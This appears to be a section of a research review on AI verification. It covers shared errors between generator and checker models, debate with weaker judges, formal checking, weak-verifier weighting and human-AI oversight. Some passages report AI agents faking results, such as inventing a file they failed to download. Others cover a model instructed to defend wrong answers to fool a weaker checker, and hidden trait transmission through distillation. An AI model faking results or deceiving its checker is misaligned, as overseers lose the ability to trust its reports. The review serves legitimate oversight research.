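A model that checks its own answers is the extreme case of shared error. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on questions about medical images, such as what an X-ray shows and on which side. Each model answered the questions, then judged its own answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers, and almost half of all their verdicts were wrong.

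Some of this could be general leniency, so Jin and colleagues had every model judge wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each generator's errors were, they found that all six models still accepted their own wrong answers more readily than the others', with odds of acceptance between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher. For example, a checker that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

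Jin and colleagues had models answer questions again without seeing the first answers, which the researchers knew were wrong. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. So the models were misreading the image in the same way twice, not just deferring to an answer they had been shown.

These errors also persisted when the models could revise their answers. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds in which each model used its own verdict and explanation as feedback. Depending on the question set, 67–96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and accepted by the model that gave them, and at most 6% were corrected.

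The study is good evidence for using a different model as the checker, but it doesn't show that a weaker one would work. All six models were fairly small, most with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Answers about medical images may also be unusually hard to check, since often the only way to test one is to look at the image again. In a smaller comparison, Jin and colleagues found that five models accepted wrong answers 22–34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones.

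### Checkers trained on the generator's output

Developers often make a cheap model by distillation, which means training a small student model on the output of a larger teacher. The student is likely to be a poor checker of its teacher, even though it is fast, familiar with the format and good for its size, because it tends to learn the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher consistently writes that 1900 was a leap year, the student will learn to write that too. It will therefore tend to miss the teacher's mistakes when checking, and it may make many others of its own.

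Removing the teacher's known mistakes from the training data would help but may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists, then trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training, although nothing in the data mentioned animals.

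This happened when the teacher and student started from the same model, and generally not when they started from different ones. Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason. If the two start with the same parameters, a small enough training step towards the teacher's output can't move the student away from what the teacher has learned, whatever the output is about.

A checker much smaller than its teacher can't have started with the same parameters, so this hidden route is unlikely to affect it. The main danger is that it copies the teacher's wrong answers. The hidden route is a greater concern if the checker is a fine-tuned copy of the generator's base model. Cloud and colleagues studied preferences and bad behaviour rather than mistakes in reasoning, so it is only a guess that blind spots spread in the same way.

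A developer can't always tell which models are related. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time, as expected, since one was built on the other. But text-unicorn, from Google, and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, did so 99.87% of the time, and the researchers knew of no public statement linking them. A developer who used one to check the other would have had a checker that made almost the same errors, despite coming from a different company.

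### Whether hard questions explain the shared errors

Two models may fail together simply because some questions are hard for both, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs. This objection applies to most of the measurements above. CAPA and the measure used by Kim and colleagues both account for accuracy, but not for some questions being harder than others or some wrong options being more likely to be chosen.

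Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added difficulty to the calculation. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.) They used item response theory, a method for analysing exam results that estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. In their version,

chance of a right response = Φ(sensitivity × ability + ease)

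Each model has an ability, and each question has an ease and a sensitivity, which is how much a model's ability affects the result. The function Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. After fitting these values, Jo and colleagues looked for correlation that those values didn't explain.

Much less correlation remained on both HELM and the Hugging Face data, and for some pairs of models a strongly positive correlation became slightly negative. On this reading, the models mostly fail together because the same questions are hard for them, not because they share another flaw.

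Jo and colleagues warn against accepting that reading too quickly, because the estimates of difficulty come from the models themselves. If every model in the data answers that 1900 was a leap year, the calculation will rate the question as very hard, and their agreement will not look unusual. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, these models' errors seemed almost uncorrelated, but the correlation appeared as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions and models can explain away any pattern of agreement.

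They couldn't settle whether the models on HELM share errors beyond those due to difficulty. They concluded that the models in the Hugging Face data do share some such errors, because those models grouped by developer and family more than by their strengths in different subjects. Goel and colleagues had run a simpler test, found that errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty was not a major reason why more capable models tend to make more similar errors.

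The objection matters less to someone relying on a check than it might seem. Jo and colleagues fitted a separate difficulty to each answer option, so a wrong option that nearly every model tends to choose counts as a hard item. This may explain why the models agree on it, but a checker with the same tendency will still accept it. The cause of the shared mistake matters more when choosing a remedy. If two models fail together because of a common origin, replacing the checker with an unrelated model should help. If the question is hard for every model, the replacement will probably fail too, and the system needs a different method, such as running code or looking up a record.

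### What changes when the checker is weaker

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reviews earlier work on shared errors and notes that this work mostly concerns discussion among equals. Much of the evidence here does too. Goel and colleagues found their trend among models of similar accuracy, and the peer-review panel didn't pair a weak reviewer with a strong author. These results therefore don't establish that a small, fixed checker shares more errors with each new generator.

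The regression by Kim and colleagues suggests that a weaker checker's mistakes are less like a strong generator's than another strong model's mistakes would be. On HELM, it implies that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation above average, and about 58% of the time if one is one standard deviation above and the other is one below. On the Hugging Face data, the figures are about 45% and 37%.

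But a weaker checker also makes more mistakes. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time, and a developer accepts its answer whenever the checker gives the same one. The table combines the HELM estimates with invented error rates for each checker.

| | Strong checker | Weak checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the generator's mistakes | 50% | 70% |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 74% | 58% |
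| Accepts the generator's wrong answers | 37% | 41% |
| Accepts the generator's right answers | 95% | 75% |
| Generator's accuracy when they agree | 95.9% | 94.3% |

The weak checker accepts slightly more of the generator's wrong answers than the strong checker does, even though its mistakes are less similar to the generator's. To accept fewer, it would have to be wrong on less than about 64% of the generator's mistakes.

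The checker's more visible fault is that it rejects a quarter of the right answers. It accepts only 72% of the generator's answers overall, so using it to estimate the generator's accuracy would give 72% instead of 90%. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, and they overrated less accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues' experiments on weak-to-strong training come closer to a direct measurement. They paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three stronger ones of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 language tasks. When trained on correct labels, the strong models averaged 86.3% accuracy and the weak ones 79.2%. Goel and colleagues estimate that a student with the combined knowledge of both could reach 89.2%. If that figure counts every question that at least one of the two got right, the weak model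 was right and the strong one wrong on 2.9% of all questions. The strong model was wrong on 13.7%, so the weak model answered only about a fifth of those correctly.

These were yes/no tasks, where two wrong answers always match, so the weak model would have agreed with about 79% of the strong model's wrong answers and 88% of its right ones. Accepting only the answers they agreed on would have raised accuracy only slightly, from 86.3% to 87.6%. If the errors had been independent, it would have reached about 96%. Mislabelled questions probably exaggerate the overlap, since correct answers from both models count as errors when the label is wrong. The models are also small and old, but a developer with a weak checker is in the same situation.

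Even a fifth can be useful in training. Weak-to-strong training improved the strong models more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the weak model's. The weak model correctly answered some questions that a strong model trained on correct labels got wrong. A strong model trained on the weak model's labels got 42% of those questions right, so it had learned some things from the weak model that correct labels hadn't taught the other strong model.

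In all these calculations the checker answers the question for itself. A checker that reads the generator's answer first may do worse. According to the studies reviewed in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, models tend to conform to answers they are shown, and small models do so most. A small checker could therefore agree with a mistake it wouldn't have made on its own. Hiding the answer removes that risk, but it doesn't help when the checker would have made the same mistake anyway.

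Gorbett and Jana's study of cross-model disagreement left out checkers weaker than their generators. A developer could start studying them without running any models, because some leaderboards publish every model's answer to every question. The developer could use those records to count how many of a generator's wrong answers each candidate checker repeats and how many of its right answers the checker matches.

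## Whether a better procedure makes up for a weaker checker

If every available checker repeats too many of the generator's mistakes, a developer can still change what the checker has to do. The system can give the checker an opponent's objections, a small factual question or a file to look up, instead of asking it to judge a whole answer. Some researchers think the choice of procedure matters more than how capable the checker is. Testing this requires measuring both how much the results change when the same checker follows a different procedure and how much they change when a different checker follows the same procedure.

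### Debate in front of a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for a weak judge to supervise strong models, since an opponent has a reason to point out flaws the judge would miss. Many of the early successes came from reading tests in which only the debaters could see the passage, so they could help the judge just by quoting it. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where they found that debate had a smaller advantage over *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. Many of these comparisons made the consultant defend an assigned answer, which was often wrong, so consultancy looked worse than it might in practice.

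Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both advantages. The judge saw the whole problem, and no model had to defend an answer it disagreed with. Each debate had four steps:

1. A strong model, the proposer, solved the problem.
2. The same model in a second role, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution.
3. Both argued their case over two rounds.
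4. A weaker model, the judge, read everything and decided whether the solution was right.

The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. The tasks were competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule for transforming grids.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Problems the judge could solve | Change in score |
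|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance, and the first fell to +7.3 with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, it did so mostly by lowering the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap in the programming tests, so the benefit there came from the criticism rather than the extra computing.

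Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles, yet it gained as much from debate as any judge but one. Elasky and colleagues think two other conditions decided whether debate helped: the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to test the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution for itself 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% of the time in debate. With only five pairs of models tested, this explanation is little more than a reasonable hypothesis.

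In the three successful pairs, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer who used the stronger model's own verdict would have done about as well. A weak judge is worth having if the critic might be dishonest, but these critics had no incentive to mislead. Rebuttals also made almost no difference, and a single critique followed by a verdict gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate.

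### A weak critic with no vote

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers, a weak model comments, and the strong model revises its answer. The weak model only has to suggest a useful direction, such as checking a boundary case or a condition that the answer ignores. It doesn't have to solve the problem or decide whether the answer is right.

Qwen3-8B solved 71.7% of 60 AIME problems on its first attempt and 75.0%, or two more problems, after revising its answers in response to feedback from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 40.0% on its own. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, a critic with 3.8 billion parameters raised Phi-4-14B's accuracy from 50.5% to 52.0%. The gain was much larger on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

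Some of this may have come from revising the answer at all rather than from the critic, because the comparison was with fresh answers, not with revision without a critique. Jin, Li and colleagues also tried reusing a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, when they could find one. The table shows the share of tasks the strong model got right at least once in 16 attempts.

| | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
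|---|---|---|
| No revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Revision after a bad critique | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| Revision after an ordinary critique | 90.4% | 90.8% |

On IFEval, most of the gain remained even with bad critiques, so the strong model probably needed little more than a prompt to reread the instructions. On the science questions, the whole gain disappeared with bad critiques, which suggests that the content of the critique mattered there.

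A weak critic can do less damage than a weak judge, because the strong model can ignore a bad comment. But the procedure produces no verdict, so it can improve an answer without giving the user a way to know whether to trust it. Jin, Li and colleagues later trained the strong model with the help of critiques. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was right, which again requires an answer key.

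### Turning a request into rules

A checker may get small facts right and still go wrong when it has to combine them. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, therefore left the combining to a program. Their system checks the record of what an AI agent did:

1. A language model breaks the user's request into small facts to establish.
2. Ordinary code reads any facts stored in a fixed format, such as prices. The model answers the remaining questions one at a time.
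3. The system writes the rules that the facts must satisfy in Dafny.
4. An automatic solver works out whether the rules hold.

In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel room from 15 March. The total is within budget, but the hotel starts a day too early, so the solver rejects the booking. The example also contains a mistake that formal checking can't catch. The user asked for the hotel to start on the arrival day, but the formal rule requires only that it start no earlier, so a booking from 18 March would pass.

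Zhou, Sheng and colleagues tested FormalJudge on agents that sometimes faked results, for example by inventing a file they had failed to download. They used Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, as both agents and judges, giving 16 pairings. Judges that only read the record were right 78–85% of the time about the smallest agent but 62–71% about the largest. With FormalJudge, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, and the 7B judge was right more than 90% of the time about the 72B agent. The smallest judge with FormalJudge beat the largest judge without it, which is the strongest support for the claim that procedure matters more than capability.

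In these figures, "right" means agreeing with the majority vote of three frontier models, so an error those models shared would count as correct. The method did much worse on everyday tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. With the 72B agent and Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, it agreed with the vote 64.2% of the time on those tasks, compared with 59.3% for a plain judge, even though Opus 4.5 was one of the three voters.

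It is also unclear how much the formal proof contributes. On the 72B agent's faked results, the same judge scored 72.7% when it wrote ordinary Python checks and 94.2% with FormalJudge. But Python can compare 750 with 800 as reliably as a solver can, so most of the advantage probably comes from asking small, separate questions, which a developer could do without Dafny.

### When a model writes the check in advance

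FormalJudge extracts its facts from an existing record. Writing a check that works for any solution is harder, as Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *VerifierBench*. They gave 19 models the instructions and software environment for 222 tasks, and each model wrote a program to accept or reject solutions it hadn't seen. The tasks involved calling software tools, changing records such as bank accounts, and fixing code. They then ran the programs on 4,993 valid and invalid solutions.

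The programs rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones. GPT-6-astra wrote the best programs overall, which accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and 5.4% of invalid ones, a multiplier of about 12 in the odds rule. GPT-5.1's programs accepted 35.2% of valid solutions and 12.9% of invalid ones, a multiplier of 2.7. Capability therefore still matters when the checker has to write the test itself.

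The software around the model mattered too. Yin and colleagues scored each model by adding its two percentages of correct verdicts and subtracting 100. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 in the common set-up and 66.2 in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6-sol fell from 52.9 in the common set-up to 26.2 in Codex. Differences this large can reverse the ranking of two models, though the set-ups also differed in how much reasoning they allowed.

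Even with a true acceptance rate of 67%, a generator usually couldn't overcome a wrongful rejection by trying again. In records for nine of the models, about nine in ten wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. In one banking task, GPT-6-astra's program listed the permitted operations but left out a harmless query that the instructions allowed. It rejected all nine valid solutions because each included that query.

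The models tested their programs before submitting them, but often in a way that couldn't expose the fault. Yin and colleagues examined 16 programs that imposed a condition the task didn't. In eight cases, the model had tested the program only on solutions that happened to meet the unnecessary condition. In the other eight, the program had never accepted a complete valid solution during the model's tests. A developer could catch the second problem by refusing to use any program that hasn't accepted at least one known valid solution. Catching the first requires testing on several valid solutions that differ from each other, and a model that explores more might help with that.

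### Looking things up with the same model

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of the procedure is to use the same model as generator and checker. *VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on long office tasks, such as writing a report from a folder of files. The generator made ten attempts at each task. The checker then compared the attempts in two separate passes, using the files as evidence. One settled claims the attempts disagreed on, and the other looked for mistakes in claims they all agreed on.

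In one worked example, two reports give a company's revenue as 100 million dollars and a third gives it as 120 million dollars. The files show that the lower figure comes from a draft and the higher one from the final accounts, which are in euros. A majority vote would have chosen both the wrong figure and the wrong currency. In one set of tasks, 34% of the values on which all ten of Opus's attempts agreed were wrong. Where the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

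Choosing the best attempt this way raised average scores by 4.4 points with Gemini and 4.1 with Opus, compared with a single attempt. Letting the checker also revise the chosen attempt increased the gains to 6.2 and 6.4 points. A checker with the same files and tools but no set procedure achieved only about half the gain from selection. So a better procedure can improve a check without a better model. But the gains are modest. These were also frontier models that could read accounts and use tools competently, and a much weaker checker might not manage the lookups.

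### Weighting many weak checkers

Weaver, the method for combining many weak checkers, turns each checker's score into a vote for or against an answer and gives more weight to the more accurate checkers. Measuring their accuracy directly would require an answer key, so *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* estimates it using weak supervision, a set of statistical methods for combining unreliable sources of labels.

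A simple version of the idea shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose each checker is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, does better than chance, and makes independent errors. Let d be twice a checker's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. For any two checkers, A and B,

2 × (how often A and B agree) − 1 = d for A × d for B

Three checkers give three such equations and three unknowns, so the system can solve for each checker's accuracy without knowing any right answers. If the checkers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, their pairwise agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%, and solving the equations with those rates gives the original accuracies.

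An acceptance then multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy), and a rejection divides them by the same factor, which is 9, 4 and 2.3 for these checkers. If the best one rejects an answer and the other two accept it, the odds change by a factor of 4 × 2.3 ÷ 9, or about 1. A majority vote would accept the answer even though the three verdicts together provide almost no evidence either way.

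Shared errors can badly distort this calculation. Suppose B and C often make the same mistakes, so they agree 80% of the time instead of 62%, and nothing else changes.

| Checker | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The calculation counts the extra agreement as accuracy, so it gives the best checker the least weight. More complex methods can allow for some dependence between checkers, but the user has to know or estimate which ones depend on each other. A small set of questions with known answers is a useful safeguard. Combining checkers also works best when they are of different kinds, such as a unit test and a language model.

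### When to pay for a stronger check

A system doesn't have to accept or reject every answer on a weak checker's word. Kiyani and colleagues worked out when it should pay for a strong check instead. Let w be the weak checker's score for an answer, and suppose for now that the score is a true probability, so that 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 are right. Let the strong check cost 1 unit, a wrongly accepted answer cost A and a wrongly rejected one cost R. The average cost of each option is then

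accept: A × (1 − w)

reject: R × w

escalate: 1

Accepting is cheaper than escalating when A × (1 − w) is less than 1, and rejecting is cheaper when R × w is less than 1. This gives the two thresholds:

accept if w > 1 − 1/A

reject if w < 1/R

In between, escalating is cheapest. (If A and R are so small that the thresholds cross, the strong check is never worth its price. Kiyani and colleagues attach their penalties to error rates rather than single mistakes, which changes the formulas slightly but leads to the same kind of policy.)

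Suppose a wrong acceptance costs 20 times as much as a strong check and a wrong rejection costs 5 times as much. The system should accept answers that score above 0.95, reject those below 0.2 and escalate the rest. The table shows this rule applied to 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right.

| Score | Answers | Right answers | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 750 | 735 | Accept | 15 × 20 = 300 |
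| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | Escalate | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| 0.10 | 150 | 15 | Reject | 15 × 5 = 75 |

The total cost is 475, compared with 1,000 for checking everything strongly and 4,000 for accepting everything.

The savings depend on the weak checker's scores being both calibrated and informative. Scores are *calibrated* if they match how often answers are right. If only 90% of the answers scoring 0.98 were right, accepting them would cost 75 × 20 = 1,500, twice the cost of escalating all 750. Scores are *informative* if they are often near 0 or 1. A checker that gave every answer 0.8 would be perfectly calibrated here, since 80% of the answers are right, but every answer would fall between the thresholds and the system would save nothing.

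Real scores are seldom well calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed a version that doesn't assume calibration. The operator in effect sets targets for the true and false acceptance rates, and the system adjusts its thresholds whenever a strong check reveals a mistake. It also sends a small random sample of answers from outside the middle range to the strong check. Without that sample, the system would never detect a checker that confidently accepted everything. The guarantee holds whatever the quality of the weak checker, with some allowance for limited data, but with a poor checker the system has to escalate more often.

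The selective policy was tested on small sudoku puzzles, with each number checked as the generator filled it in. With a strong check at every step, the system solved 44.2% of puzzles and used 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The selective policy solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, and the weak checker alone solved 33.6%. On hard mathematics problems, the policy saved fewer strong checks because the weak scores were less decisive. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8.

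The guarantee covers only the average over all answers. A system could meet a target of accepting 5% of wrong answers while accepting nearly every wrong answer of one kind. Coherent mistakes, such as 25/36 in the primes problem, are the most likely to be accepted this way because they get high scores.

### Questioning the generator

An interactive proof tests a claim through a series of questions rather than judging it all at once. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, adapted the idea to language models with no special training for it. The generator answers a multiple-choice question and gives three to five checkable claims in support. The checker then accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. If challenged, the generator has to defend the claim or change its answer, and the exchange can continue for up to 12 turns. The system treats an answer as reliable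 only if the checker accepts it and the generator never changed it, since a change suggests that the generator was uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues later reported how often right and wrong first answers passed this test. Half of the results below use Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

| Questions | Generator | Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Multiplier |
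|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 | 12.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 | 4.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 | 2.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 | 0.8 |

The two Claude rows are the most informative because they use the same models and procedure and differ only in the questions. On GPQA, Haiku's acceptance of an answer was good evidence that it was right, but on Humanity's Last Exam it was no evidence, and possibly slight evidence that it was wrong. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku could challenge only the claims it partly understood, and accepted the ones it couldn't assess. The procedure relies on the checker asking good questions, so it doesn't help a checker that knows too little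 to ask them.

The exact figures for GPQA are uncertain. In the May paper by Sedoc and colleagues, Haiku accepted 77% of Sonnet's answers, and 84.2% of those were right. In the later paper, it accepted 55%, and 93.5% of those were right. In the May tests, requiring Haiku to issue at least one challenge before accepting raised accuracy from 84.2% to 89.9% but lowered the share of answers it accepted to 65%. A simpler method is to have Sonnet answer each question eight times and check whether the answers match. In the same tests, all eight matched on 72% of questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. Questioning used fewer model calls, three to six per question, but was not more accurate. The two methods caught different mistakes, and on the 107 questions where both marked the answer as reliable, 96.3% of the answers were right.

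Zhang and colleagues also tested a dishonest generator. They gave Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defences. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the checker was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing, Haiku accepted 9.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Haiku had accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes, about 15%, than of its deliberate falsehoods, probably because the falsehoods covered all 198 questions, including many that Haiku could answer, while honest mistakes are concentrated on hard ones. The low acceptance rates for falsehoods are therefore a poor guide to how often a dishonest generator would succeed if it lied only on questions the checker couldn't answer. Sonnet also lacked the training against its checker that generators get in prover–verifier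 games.

### People with an AI assistant

Several of these procedures help a weak checker by giving it something written by a stronger model. A study of people shows how that can go wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was lying and whether a factual statement was true. Three people judged each question, and the researchers took their most common answer.

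Without help, people answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet. But they were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, so someone who could always tell which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. The two AI models' errors also resembled each other more than people's errors resembled either model's. People could therefore be useful checkers even though they were no more accurate than Sonnet.

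Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The answers came in random order, and people couldn't see which one Sonnet preferred. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| | Sonnet suggests answers | Gemini splits the question |
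|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy where the AI was wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| The same, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change in accuracy where the AI was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Overall accuracy with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem. People agreed with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. If all the questions had been yes/no, their agreement with Sonnet would have multiplied the odds that Sonnet was right by about 1.2 without help and 1.05 with help.

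Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. On a test of whether models were lying, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. Dividing the work didn't necessarily give people much to do either. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts.

The comparison was observational, so it doesn't prove that the assistance caused the drop. The assistants also worked without web search, while the comparison models could search on two of the eight sets of questions, so the figures don't directly measure how people responded to the advice they saw. But the drop is large, and it appeared with both kinds of assistance.

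Shi and colleagues also tried using confidence to decide when to believe the person and when to believe the AI, much as the two-threshold policy decides when to escalate. They compared 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and pairings. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination afterwards, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than relying on whichever of the two was more accurate. The confidence scores weren't informative enough. Recalibrating them made them better estimates of accuracy overall but didn't reliably improve how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

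They suggest giving people evidence instead of answers. In an earlier fact-checking study by one of them, Rishub Jain, and other colleagues, people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict. People could also record their own judgment before they see any advice. The hardest test for either approach would be answers the AI gets wrong with high confidence, which escalation would miss.
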